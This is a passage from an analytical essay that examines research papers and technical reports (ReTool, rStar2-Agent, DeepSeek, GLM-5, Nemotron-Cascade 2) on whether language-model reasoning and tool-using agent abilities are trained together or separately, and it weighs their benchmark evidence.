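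Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, come closer to the missing comparison because they tested models with and without an interpreter. They began with two Qwen3 "Thinking" models that already reasoned well. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard contest problems, offering a Python tool lowered the larger model's accuracy from 66.0% to 58.0% and the smaller model's from 54.3% to 50.3%. The larger model made essentially no tool calls, and the smaller one made hardly any. A model can evidently reason at a high level without tending to act, even when acting would help.

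They then fine-tuned the smaller model on tool-using solutions alone. Its accuracy with the tool rose to 53.5%, but its accuracy without the tool dropped from 54.3% to 34.1%. Without the interpreter, the model still wrote programs, made up their output and often ran out of tokens. Adding text-only solutions to the training set brought its accuracy without the tool back to 49.0% and barely lowered its accuracy with the tool. This training was imitation, not reinforcement learning, and Cheng and colleagues report that a later reinforcement-learning stage improved performance in both settings. Still, the drop supports the doubt that gpt-oss raised about tool-free scores.

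### rStar2-Agent: from almost no AIME problems to most of them

Shang and colleagues started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it to imitate 222,000 examples of function calls, coding, instruction-following and chat, deliberately leaving out examples of long reasoning. The resulting model could call tools but did very badly on the AIME. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, for 510 steps over three stages.

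| Stage | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 222,000 examples, no long reasoning | 3.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning 1 | 42,000 problems, at most 8,000 tokens per attempt | 72.1% | 64.2% |
| Reinforcement learning 2 | Same problems, at most 12,000 tokens | 77.0% | 64.8% |
| Reinforcement learning 3 | The 17,300 harder problems, at most 12,000 tokens | 80.6% | 69.8% |

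The third stage follows from how GRPO learns, which is by comparing attempts at the same problem. By the end of the second stage, the model solved more than 70% of the problems in a batch on every attempt, so those problems no longer provided a training signal.

ReTool's cold start had already shown the model long solutions containing code. rStar2-Agent had no such examples, so it learned both long reasoning and the use of Python within it in the same reinforcement-learning run. This makes it one of the clearest examples of the two abilities being produced jointly, but it does not show that tools were necessary. Alibaba's own reasoning version of the 14-billion-parameter model, which works in text, scores practically the same as rStar2-Agent, with 79.3% on AIME 2024 and 70.4% on AIME 2025. The main difference is length. On AIME 2024, Alibaba's model used about 14,700 tokens per response and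 rStar2-Agent about 9,300.

### Better at science, no better at calling functions

rStar2-Agent's reinforcement learning contained only mathematics, so its scores in other fields show what carried over. On GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, it rose from 42.1% before reinforcement learning to 60.9% after. On BFCL v3, a general benchmark of tool use that tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right inputs, it went from 63.1% to 60.8%. Shang and colleagues regard the second pair as comparable and conclude that the training improved reasoning elsewhere without affecting unrelated abilities.

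The GPQA result favours the view that reasoning and tool use grow together. Training the model to reason by running code also improved its answers in a subject the training never covered, so the model learned more than techniques for contest problems. Python was available during the GPQA test, but it probably explains little of the gain, since tools barely changed the larger gpt-oss model's GPQA score at high effort.

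The BFCL result, however, counts against the joint-training argument. According to step 4 of that argument, joint training with constant practice at writing tool calls, as in this run, should produce both reasoning and tool use. The later version of the model scores far higher than the earlier one on the AIME but slightly lower on BFCL, the only general test of tool use here. The two versions share a base model, which removes many of the usual doubts about comparing different products. But the BFCL difference is only 2.3 percentage points, too small to be strong evidence.

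The flat score could also have more ordinary explanations. The imitation stage had included 165,000 examples of function calls and code in the same format, which may have left little room for easy gains, and Alibaba's reasoning version of the model scores only 61.5% on the same benchmark. The model did get better at the tool it practised with, since the error rate in its Python calls fell. Its handling of functions in general did not improve, so "tool use" may be too broad a name for what the run taught.

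Before this training, the model solved only 3.3% of AIME 2024 problems but was already as good at calling functions as models that solve about 80%. This would be strong evidence against the dependence claim if BFCL measured agency, but BFCL tests much smaller tasks than several days of independent work, and longer tasks may need reasoning that single function calls do not.

### Do tools make new solutions possible?

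The results so far do not settle why tools help. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue that tools let a model reach solutions it could not reach in text alone. They start from a theorem by Wu and colleagues about text-only training, which says that if a model gives a solution a probability of exactly zero, reinforcement learning cannot discover it, because the model never writes it and so is never rewarded for it. Wu and colleagues call this limit an "invisible leash", and Lin and Xu claim that tools remove it.

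Their two-part proof concerns a model's "empirical support", the set of trajectories to which it assigns a probability of at least some small ε.

1. A model with a tool can do everything that the text-only model can, because it is free to ignore the tool.
2. Imagine a problem whose answer requires the output of a random oracle, a black box that assigns each input a random string of m bits. A model with access to the box looks the string up. A model without access must guess, so its chance of producing the same solution is smaller by a factor of 2^m. For a large enough m, that chance falls below ε.

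The second part is sound but fairly easy to establish. A telephone directory lets a person find a stranger's number, which nobody could work out by thinking, without improving the person's reasoning. The point also has little bearing on mathematics, where a patient reasoner could in principle compute by hand whatever the program would.

The first part has a gap, because ignoring the tool some of the time keeps a text solution's probability above zero, but the theorem requires it to stay above ε. Suppose ε is 1% and the text-only model finds a certain solution in 1.5% of its attempts. If the same model uses a tool half the time when given one, it may find that text solution in only 0.75% of attempts, and the solution drops out of the set. The gap matters in practice, given that Cheng and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they merely offered models a tool.

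Lin and Xu have a more practical argument, based on length. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of Python, whereas checking each number in prose would take millions of tokens, far more than any model's limit. So for any fixed token budget, there are methods that a model can carry out with code but not in text. This seems right, and it probably explains much of what tools do in practice. However, Lin and Xu count methods, not problems solved, and a model that can't carry out one method can still solve the problem if there is a shortcut. For example, a text-only model can't add the numbers from 1 to ten million one by one, but it can multiply 10,000,000 by 10,000,001 and halve the result in one line.

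Both arguments assume that the underlying model is the same with and without the tool. They therefore apply only to the effect of having access to the tool, not to whether training with one makes a model a better reasoner.

Lin and Xu's main experiment does involve training, but it doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the tool. They trained Qwen3-8B with a Python interpreter on 10,000 mathematics problems and compared it with the original Qwen3-8B working in text. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which at large k approximates the range of problems a model can solve at all. On 512 hard olympiad problems, the tool model scored 51.3% with one attempt and 82.0% with 256, compared with 35.9% and 68.4% for the text model. Within 256 attempts, 15.4% of the problems were solved only by the tool model and 1.8% only by the text model.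 Because the tool model also had extra training, either the tool or the training could have produced its lead. The same is true of its lead of about 9 points on abstract problems that hardly lend themselves to computation.

*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, between models that had the same training budget with and without a tool. It tests them on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The reinforcement-learning method, RLOO, resembles GRPO but compares each attempt with the average of the others.

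| | Without tool, one attempt | With tool, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 26.4% | 35.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 56.6% |

The tool still helped, and the gap was slightly larger at 16 attempts (74.0% to 66.6%). But reinforcement learning added 24 points without the tool and 21 with it, so on this puzzle at least, a model could get most of the improvement without ever making a tool call.

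In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) remove the difference in access by giving the untrained and trained models the same search tool. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 200 questions that require two searches. They then gave each version 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five searches per attempt. On questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the number solved at least once rose from 77 to 81 out of 100, with five questions gained and one lost. Zhai and colleagues take this as proof that reinforcement learning extends what an agent can do. The evidence is weak, because if each of those six questions had been equally likely to be gained or lost, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. A model that misses a question 64 times may also solve it on the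 65th attempt.

Shang and colleagues are more pessimistic about their much larger run. When they continued training rStar2-Agent past step 510, its performance collapsed, and neither longer responses nor more tool calls per attempt prevented it. They suspect that their method cannot reliably take a model's reasoning beyond what it acquired in pretraining. If so, that would weaken the claim that tools let models exceed this limit.

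Training can change how often a model uses its tool without much effect on its results. Lin and Xu wanted their model to run code earlier, so they first added a bonus for early code use to the reward. Training broke down because the rewards for correctness cancel out in a group where every answer is correct, leaving only the bonus. Roughly half of the correct attempts then get a negative advantage for using code too late. Lin and Xu next tried adding a small, capped adjustment directly to the advantages of correct attempts. The first piece of code moved from about 4,000 tokens into the response to about 1,000, and the average number of code runs rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per problem. Accuracy on AIME 2025 did not measurably change.

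Practice with a tool may largely teach a model to reason. Zhai and colleagues traced their agent's improvement mainly to how it used the information it had found, and much less to what it searched for. But the same training did not improve its mathematics without tools, where it solved 84 problems out of 100 both before and after. rStar2-Agent was trained on mathematics problems and improved at science. The two training runs differ in size, tool and much else, but their results are consistent with the idea that the kind of reasoning that improves depends more on the content of the problems than on whether the model has a tool.

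## DeepSeek: separate specialists combined into one model

ReTool and rStar2-Agent each learned one subject with one tool. A company building a general model must decide whether to teach mathematics, software repair and web search in the same training run or in separate ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published its choice for three successive designs.

| Model | Date | Training in reasoning and tool use |
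|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, without tools |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Separate specialists write examples for one model, which then has a single stage of mixed reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Separate specialists act as teachers for one model, with no mixed stage |

### DeepSeek-R1: reasoning without tools

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. It applied GRPO to problems in mathematics, programming and logic, using simple rules to reward correct answers in the right format. In a first experiment, R1-Zero, this alone raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with training the model to imitate example responses.

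According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model cannot use tools such as search engines and calculators to improve its answers. DeepSeek expected to fix this in the next version, because "it is not hard to build an RL environment" for tool use. It had also done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where checking each attempt takes a long time, and saw no huge improvement over DeepSeek-V3 on such work. Like o1-preview, R1 is a strong reasoner whose developer left tools out, so it supports the separate-production claim. Its stated weakness reflects what DeepSeek had not yet trained, and doesn't show that reasoning training leaves a model unable to act.

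Scores from successive training stages give some idea of how much practical skill the model gained as its reasoning improved. Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages.

| After this stage | AIME 2024 | Aider-Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small imitation stage | 59.0% | 6.7% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 25.6% | 44.6% |
| Imitation, now with general and software-engineering examples | 78.1% | 44.8% | 45.6% |
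| Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 53.3% | 49.2% |

Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the code-editing score by 19 points, though part of that gain may be recovered ability, since R1-Zero had already scored 12.2%. The next stage raised the score by another 19 points, while AIME rose by only 4. Practical programming skill seems to have improved partly along with reasoning and partly through training on programming examples.

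### DeepSeek-V3.2: specialists, then one mixed stage

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes DeepSeek's next design. DeepSeek first trained a set of specialist models from the same pretrained checkpoint, each in one domain. The specialists covered writing, general question answering and six other domains: mathematics, programming, general logical reasoning, general agentic tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. Each specialist went through its own large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then trained a single model to imitate examples the specialists produced. DeepSeek says that models trained this way scored only marginally below the specialists and that later reinforcement learning closed the gap, but it gives no figures for either claim.

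In the later stage, DeepSeek trained the model jointly on reasoning, agent tasks and alignment (here, training on human preferences) in one GRPO run of thousands of steps. DeepSeek used rules to score the outcomes of reasoning and agent tasks, and a model to grade responses to general requests against a marking scheme for each prompt. The company says the single stage balances the domains and avoids catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier skill while learning a later one.

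This is plausible because, as long as mathematics problems stay in the training mix, an update that makes the model worse at mathematics soon lowers its reward. But DeepSeek doesn't compare the result with a version trained in stages, so readers have to take the claim on trust. DeepSeek's worry about forgetting also suggests that reasoning and tool use don't always improve together, since it would otherwise have little reason to worry.

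Every domain included a "thinking" mode with a long chain of reasoning and a mode that answers directly, so the agentic-coding specialist learned to reason as well as act. The mathematics specialist better fits the claim that the two abilities can be produced separately, provided that DeepSeek trained it without tools. DeepSeek's description of the specialists does not specify whether it did.

### Joining reasoning and tool calls with a prompt

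Reasoning and tool use were more clearly separate in DeepSeek's initial examples, where one set contained long reasoning without tools and the other contained tool calls without reasoning. DeepSeek needed some trajectories with both before reinforcement learning could strengthen the combination, and it produced them by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. Its illustration uses one programming exercise, swapping every two neighbouring items in a linked list.

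1. In the reasoning data, the system prompt tells the model to reason inside a marked section before it gives the final answer.
2. In the tool data, the system prompt describes a Python tool and the format for calling it. The model makes several calls and answers, with no written reasoning.
3. A combined prompt tells the model that it may call Python during its reasoning, up to 20 times. It should start early and prefer running code to working things out in words.

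DeepSeek expected that a model that follows both kinds of instruction could also follow the two together. It concedes that the resulting behaviour may not be robust, but the model sometimes produced the trajectories DeepSeek wanted. Even if only 2 of 16 attempts combine reasoning with tool calls, GRPO makes the combination more common when those two succeed and the rest fail.

This cold start is the best evidence in DeepSeek's work that a model can learn reasoning and tool use from separate examples and combine them afterwards. But DeepSeek doesn't report how often the combined prompt worked before reinforcement learning began, so it's unclear how much of the combination came from the prompt.

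### 85,000 agent tasks and the claim of generalisation

DeepSeek lists four groups of agent tasks for reinforcement learning.

| Tasks | Number | Environment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code agent | 24,667 | Real | Extracted from existing sources |
| Search agent | 50,275 | Real | Synthetic |
| General agent | 4,417 | Synthetic | Synthetic |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | Real | Extracted from existing sources |

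Code-interpreter tasks, the kind that ReTool and rStar2-Agent were trained on, make up only 7% of the total. DeepSeek built the code-agent tasks from GitHub bug reports and their fixes. It kept a case only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests.

An AI agent built the general tasks. It filled a database, wrote functions for querying it, wrote a problem and a program to check solutions, and then made the problem harder step by step. In DeepSeek's example, a traveller leaving Hangzhou wants a three-day itinerary that never repeats a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant, with limits on meals and tickets that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Such a plan is hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments.

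The finished model scored 45.9% on MCP-Universe, 38.0% on MCP-Mark and 35.2% on Tool-Decathlon, three benchmarks that connect a model to a wide range of outside software. The best scores among the other open models DeepSeek tested were 35.6%, 24.4% and 17.6%. Because V3.2's reinforcement learning did not include these environments or tools, DeepSeek concludes that the model generalises its reasoning strategies to unfamiliar agent tasks. Its lead over other companies' models is weak evidence for this, since those models differ from V3.2 in almost every way.

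In a smaller but more informative experiment, DeepSeek started with V3.2 after its imitation training and used reinforcement learning on the synthetic general tasks alone, with extended reasoning switched off. Scores rose substantially on MCP-Universe, MCP-Mark and τ²-bench, a test of simulated customer service. DeepSeek also tested V3.2-Exp, an earlier release whose agent training had covered only code and search, and found no such improvement.

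V3.2-Exp is a separate release, not a copy of the same checkpoint, so it is not a matched control. Still, the result agrees with rStar2-Agent's flat score on general function calls. Practice at searching the web or repairing software may do little to improve a model's use of unfamiliar tools. If so, the "Agents" rung covers several abilities that developers have to train separately.

The experiment also fits poorly with DeepSeek's phrase about "reasoning strategies", because the tool scores rose without extended reasoning. This is some evidence against the strong form of the dependence claim. It would be stronger evidence if the starting model had not already imitated the reasoning specialists.

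### V3.2-Speciale: the same family, trained on reasoning alone

DeepSeek also trained a variant called V3.2-Speciale on reasoning data only, relaxing the penalty for long responses and adding data and a reward method for mathematical proofs. The table gives scores for both models, with the average response length in brackets.

| Benchmark | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1% (16,000 tokens) | 96.0% (23,000) |
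| HMMT February 2025, a university-run mathematics contest | 92.5% (19,000) | 99.2% (27,000) |
| IMOAnswerBench, olympiad problems | 78.3% (27,000) | 84.5% (45,000) |
| Codeforces rating | 2,386 (42,000) | 2,701 (77,000) |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% (7,000) | 85.7% (16,000) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 25.1% (21,000) | 30.6% (35,000) |

Speciale also reached gold-medal level without tools or internet access at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42, and at the International Olympiad in Informatics, scoring 492 out of 600. To help it reach these scores, DeepSeek sampled 500 programs per informatics problem and filtered them down to 50 submissions, and had the model repeatedly check and revise its mathematical proofs.

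Speciale is the best candidate for a system that has reached the "Reasoners" rung without training for the "Agents" rung. It supports the separate-production claim more strongly than o1-preview did, because its scores are far higher and DeepSeek states explicitly that it was trained only on reasoning data.

The comparison with V3.2 falls short of the experiment on identical copies that would settle the matter, for two reasons. First, Speciale's responses are roughly 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as V3.2's, and DeepSeek credits its higher scores to the extra reasoning tokens, so the gap doesn't show that agent training weakened V3.2's reasoning. Second, *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives no agent scores for Speciale. The results show that training on reasoning alone is enough for excellent reasoning, but not whether it also makes a model good at using tools.

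### DeepSeek-V4 and on-policy distillation

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company reports that it kept the specialists but replaced the mixed stage entirely with on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation, a student model imitates text that a teacher model has written. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, explains the drawback, which is that the student practises on the teacher's text but must later continue from its own, mistakes included. On-policy distillation trains the student on what it writes itself:

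1. The student attempts a task, making tool calls if it needs them.
2. The teacher for that domain doesn't attempt the task. It processes the student's text and, at each position, computes a probability for every token that could come next.
3. The training procedure shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each of those positions.

DeepSeek used more than ten teachers and gives the loss as

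$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right),$$

where π_θ is the student, π_{E_i} is the i-th of N specialists, and w_i is that specialist's weight. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. At a single position it equals

$$\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{E_i}(v)},$$

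with v running over all the tokens in the vocabulary.

As a simplified example, suppose an agent has three possible next moves. The student assigns 60% probability to searching, 30% to running a program and 10% to answering, while the teacher assigns 20%, 70% and 10%. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.6 log 3 + 0.3 log (3/7) + 0.1 log 1, or about 0.41. If training moves the student to 40%, 50% and 10%, the divergence falls to about 0.11, and it reaches zero when the two distributions match. Because the student's probabilities weight the sum, the loss is especially high where the student assigns high probability to a token and the teacher assigns it almost none.

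DeepSeek explains that the student is meant to follow the mathematics expert on mathematics and the coding expert on programming, although the first formula, taken literally, pulls the student towards every specialist at once.

The method gives much finer feedback than GRPO because a teacher can penalize the specific tokens that made a program crash, even in an attempt that eventually succeeds. But its loss contains no reward for a correct answer, so it does not directly train the student to outperform its teachers.

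DeepSeek says that distillation avoids the performance loss that is common when developers average the parameters of several models or use mixed reinforcement learning. Its previous paper had recommended mixed reinforcement learning because it balances the domains. DeepSeek may have learned from experience, but neither paper contains a comparison that would justify the change. The benchmark tables in *DeepSeek-V4* compare the finished model with rivals and across its own settings, but not with the specialists.

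*No Pain, More Gain* (2026) offers one reason why a mixed run could be difficult: it combines domains whose data, rewards and attempt lengths may differ widely. A small comparison in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) is more favorable to mixed training. On four kinds of reasoning task, distillation from several teachers quickly approached the specialists' average of 44.7 and then levelled off. Mixed reinforcement learning improved more slowly but finished higher, at 47.7. A method that used both the reward and the teachers reached 58.8. The comparison covers only reasoning tasks, so it doesn't directly show how these methods would compare on agent tasks.

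V4's scores show that one set of parameters can hold both abilities at a high level. At maximum reasoning effort, the larger V4 model scored 95.2% on the February 2026 HMMT contest and 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Turning extended reasoning off lowered the contest score to 31.7%, but the software score only to 73.6%. This difference supports the claim that the two abilities should be measured separately. It is much weaker evidence that an agent can do without reasoning, because the model had already learned from reasoning specialists and an agent can work through a problem in its tool calls.

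### How much the merged model loses

The available measurements of the loss from merging come from other groups. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) had already proposed the method DeepSeek uses, distillation from several specialists, as a general recipe. In a follow-up, *MOPD* (2026), the merged MiMo-V2-Flash matched or beat the relevant teacher on most benchmarks.

In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that such success depends on how far the specialists have moved from their common starting point. They trained six specialists from one model, first with heavy imitation and then with reinforcement learning, and tried several ways of merging them. The table shows the two domains closest to the ladder's rungs, and its last column covers all six.

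| Model | Agentic business tasks | General reasoning | Share of specialists' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.90 | 75.26 | 0% |
| Specialist in that domain | 74.56 | 79.22 | 100% |
| Average of all parameters | 71.94 | 74.40 | 24.1% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 69.26 | 75.87 | 30.0% |
| Full recipe | 74.30 | 78.90 | 97.0% |

After plain distillation, the model was worse at agent tasks than before it had any specialist teaching. Averaging the parameters lowered scores in these two domains and raised them in the other four. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar "see-saw effect", in which averaging parameters or fine-tuning on one domain after another improves one domain at the expense of another.

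Liang and colleagues' full recipe starts distillation from the averaged parameters. It concentrates on questions that a specialist answers correctly and the starting model does not, and it gives each specialist equal weight regardless of response length. A frozen copy of the averaged model serves as an extra teacher to limit how far the student drifts. The result is impressive, but the specialists' gains were small. They were on average only 3.6 points better than the starting model, and the agent specialist was only 1.7 points better. The result therefore doesn't show that a merger would preserve a gain of 50 points.

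*MOPD* reports a failed run in which the model lost almost all its ability in contest mathematics but not in software repair. With a mathematics teacher whose probabilities were close to the student's, a merged 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 51.8% on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and 50.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair. When the mathematics teacher was a much larger Qwen3 model whose probabilities matched the student's less closely, one version of the loss reduced the AIME score to 0.9%, while the SWE-bench score was 51.2%.

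That model is somewhat like KF, the patient who could form long-term memories without a working short-term store, because it could still do agent-like work after losing a skill that ladders place lower. But repairing software takes plenty of reasoning, and the model may have failed only on mathematics problems, for example by producing garbled text. It was also a single run, and a different loss with the same teacher kept the AIME score at 45.6%. So the run is good evidence that training can destroy one kind of reasoning without harming an agent task, but poor evidence that agents can do without reasoning.

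### What merging implies about separate production

The successful mergers are evidence against strong interference between reasoning and tool use. Liang and colleagues trained a single model that came within half a point of specialists of the same size in both, which would be very unlikely if the two skills competed heavily for the same parameters.

It is harder to tell from a merger whether the abilities are distinct. All the specialists in these studies begin as copies of one model, which has already learned a great deal of reasoning and coding. Specialists that still differ little from that model are easy to combine, whatever they have learned, so an easy merger may reflect short training more than separate abilities.

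Developers also differ in how they divide the specialists. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists in three families, with mathematics, science and code in one family and agents and tools in another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two experts, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and the other for helpfulness, safety and conversation. Both groups of developers then used on-policy distillation to produce a single model. Solar's division matches the one between Reasoners and Agents, but Beam combines the two in one expert, so the boundary looks more like the developers' choice than a requirement of training.

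V4's design exposes a weakness in the joint-training argument. Its final distillation run counts as joint training because it changes the same parameters for reasoning and tool use, but it mostly copies abilities that the specialists acquired earlier in separate runs. A model's final run can therefore cover both abilities without having produced them together.

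## GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade 2: reasoning and agent training in sequence

DeepSeek trained its specialists side by side, but Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, trained a single model on reasoning first and then on agent tasks. *GLM-5* (2026) describes the resulting 744-billion-parameter model. Of the recipes described so far, this one looks most like the step from Reasoners to Agents on OpenAI's ladder.

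### GLM-5's four stages

After pretraining, GLM-5 went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and then three stages of reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Data | Learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Conversation, reasoning problems, coding and agent trajectories | Imitation of the examples, skipping any mistakes in them |
| Reasoning | Mathematics, science, code and tool-integrated reasoning | Right or wrong final result |
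| Agent tasks | Over 10,000 software-engineering environments, plus terminal tasks and web searches | Success of the whole attempt, compared with the average attempt |
| General requests | Writing, translation, question answering, role-play | Fixed rules and scores from other models, with human-written responses as a guide to style |

For the reasoning stage, Zhipu looked for mathematics and science problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models from OpenAI and Google could solve. It used a version of GRPO with 32 attempts per problem.

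The software tasks in the agent stage came from real bug reports and feature requests covering nine programming languages. For the search tasks, Zhipu built a graph of facts from more than two million web pages and turned parts of it into questions that require several linked searches. It removed every question that a reasoning model without tools answered correctly even once in eight attempts, as well as those that a basic search agent could solve in a few steps. The remaining questions therefore require action in a fairly strict sense, although the reasoning model probably lacked facts more than the ability to act.

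### Tools before the agent stage

However, about a quarter of the reasoning stage was tool-integrated reasoning, the kind of training that produced ReTool and rStar2-Agent, because Zhipu kept the stage's four domains roughly balanced. For these tasks, Zhipu reused its harder mathematics and science problems and added questions designed to require outside tools. It reports stable and significant gains in all four domains, which suggests that training with and without tools did not conflict much at this stage.

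The model had been trained on tool calls even earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, when it learned to think before every response and every tool call. Fine-tuning followed mid-training, a phase after pretraining in which the model predicts text from a more selective collection. During mid-training, Zhipu lengthened the text the model could handle from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 and then 200,000, and increased the share of synthetic agent trajectories in the later steps. The mid-training data also included about 10 million pairs of software issues and the code changes that addressed them.

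GLM-5's training stages therefore changed the proportions of reasoning and agent work without fully separating the two. Unlike o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5 was never a Reasoner without agent training. The sequence is weak evidence for the separate-production claim, even though the stage names match the ladder's rungs.

### Repairing the damage from later stages

Zhipu found that training a model on one objective after another could steadily degrade abilities it had gained earlier. DeepSeek had mixed its tasks in a single stage partly to avoid this forgetting.

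To recover the lost skills, Zhipu ended training with on-policy distillation, using GLM-5's own checkpoints from the earlier stages as teachers. It drew the questions from each teacher's training data. Because distillation provides feedback on every token, one attempt per question was enough.

The need for this repair counts against the idea that reasoning and agency always grow together. But *GLM-5*'s account of the training does not report how large the losses were or which stage caused them. The general stage might have caused most of them, since it rewards warmth and style as well as correctness. It is also puzzling that the skills to recover include those from the general stage, which came last and so had no later stage to damage them.

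There is experimental evidence for one kind of loss from staged training. *GLM-4.5* (2025), Zhipu's report on an earlier model, compares two ways of training a small model to reason at length. One run allowed responses of up to 64,000 tokens from the start, while the other began with a lower limit and raised it in steps. The second run lost performance early and never fully recovered. The starting model had already learned to write very long responses, and the lower limit made it unlearn this. rStar2-Agent did well with a rising limit, but it started without long reasoning, so the early limits couldn't make it unlearn that skill.

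### Reasoning as a building block

*GLM-4.5* also describes mastery of mathematics, programming and science as "a fundamental building block" for complex agentic behaviour. This is close to what Kevin Weil said of o1. It amounts to a claim that agentic ability depends on reasoning, though not necessarily the strong version of that claim.

Zhipu's account of the training includes no test of the claim. Its reasoning experiments vary problem difficulty, the length limit, the randomness of the model's output, the loss calculation and the quality of the science questions, but none compares agents that had reasoning training with agents that did not. A direct test would train one copy of a model on reasoning and then on agent tasks, and train a second copy on agent tasks alone, using the same amount of computation.

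GLM-4.5's own design only loosely fits the claim that agents must first become excellent reasoners. Zhipu trained separate experts for reasoning, agent tasks and conversation, then distilled them into one model. Each expert began with a small set of examples containing long chains of reasoning, so the agent expert did learn to reason to some extent. But it apparently did not build on the reasoning expert's reinforcement learning. If so, the design is compatible with agents needing a fair amount of reasoning, but does not support the stronger claim.

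Zhipu also claims that reinforcement learning on web search and software engineering improved general tool use and work in a terminal, but it gives no figures. The claim is in tension with DeepSeek's result for V3.2-Exp, whose agent training covered the same two fields.

### Nemotron-Cascade 2: an order based on interference

The chip company Nvidia also trains models in sequence, but for different reasons. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, describe a 30-billion-parameter model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 mathematics and informatics olympiads. After supervised fine-tuning, it went through these stages:

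1. Instruction following, with rules that a program can check, such as a limit of 200 words.
2. A joint stage with 55% multiple-choice questions in science and technology, 30% tool calling in a simulated workplace and 15% output in a required format.
3. On-policy distillation from three of the model's own checkpoints.
4. Training on human preferences.
5. Questions about long documents.
6. Competitive programming, with 3,500 hard problems.
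7. Software repair, first without an agent's tools and then as an agent with up to 200 turns per attempt.

The long agent tasks come last, which fits the capability ladder. But tool calling comes in the second stage, well before the hard programming problems, so the training order is not simply reasoning followed by action.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the best training order depends on how a model behaves and learns, and they try to choose one in which the domains interfere with each other as little as possible. For example, they found that instruction training could lower scores for human preference, while later preference training hardly affected instruction following. They therefore put instruction training first, so that the preference stage could recover the lost preference scores. Training for their previous model did not follow this order, and they attribute the change to better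 fine-tuning data and more complex environments.

This rule is sensible, but it is more about keeping training in one skill from harming another than about which skills are prerequisites for others. If training in A harms B but training in B does not harm A, A should come first even if B does not depend on it. The evidence for the rule is also limited to observations of such harm, since Yang and colleagues do not compare complete runs in different orders.

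Nemotron-Cascade 2 trains domains together when they appear not to conflict. In the joint stage, scores rose on a test of general knowledge, on τ²-bench (the simulated customer service) and on instruction following. The three kinds of task also take a similar time to attempt and check, so fast tasks do not have to wait for slow ones. Long documents have a separate training stage because mixing in other domains lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks.

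Even a carefully chosen order did not prevent every loss of ability. Yang and colleagues report that some of the reinforcement learning shortened the model's reasoning and could hurt its mathematics. They therefore used the model from before any reinforcement learning as the mathematics teacher for the distillation stage. In a trial on mathematics alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score within 30 steps from 89.9% to 92.0%, the teacher's level. The earlier stages had probably lowered the score by about two points. The finished model scored 92.4%, so nearly all its ability at this contest came from imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

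The imitation data for software engineering kept some reasoning and acting apart, with extended reasoning in the code-repair examples but not in the agent trajectories. Yang and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning on code repair alone, without an agent's tools, would help the model work as an agent. Its average score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 41.9% to 44.3% in a fixed procedure like the one OpenAI used for o1-preview, and from 49.8% to 50.8% when it worked as an agent. A building-block view predicts a gain when the model works as an agent, but this one amounts to five problems out of 500 and could be chance. The model had also learned from 125,000 agent trajectories beforehand, so the training at most made an existing agent slightly better at repairing code.

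### Nemotron 3: all environments at once

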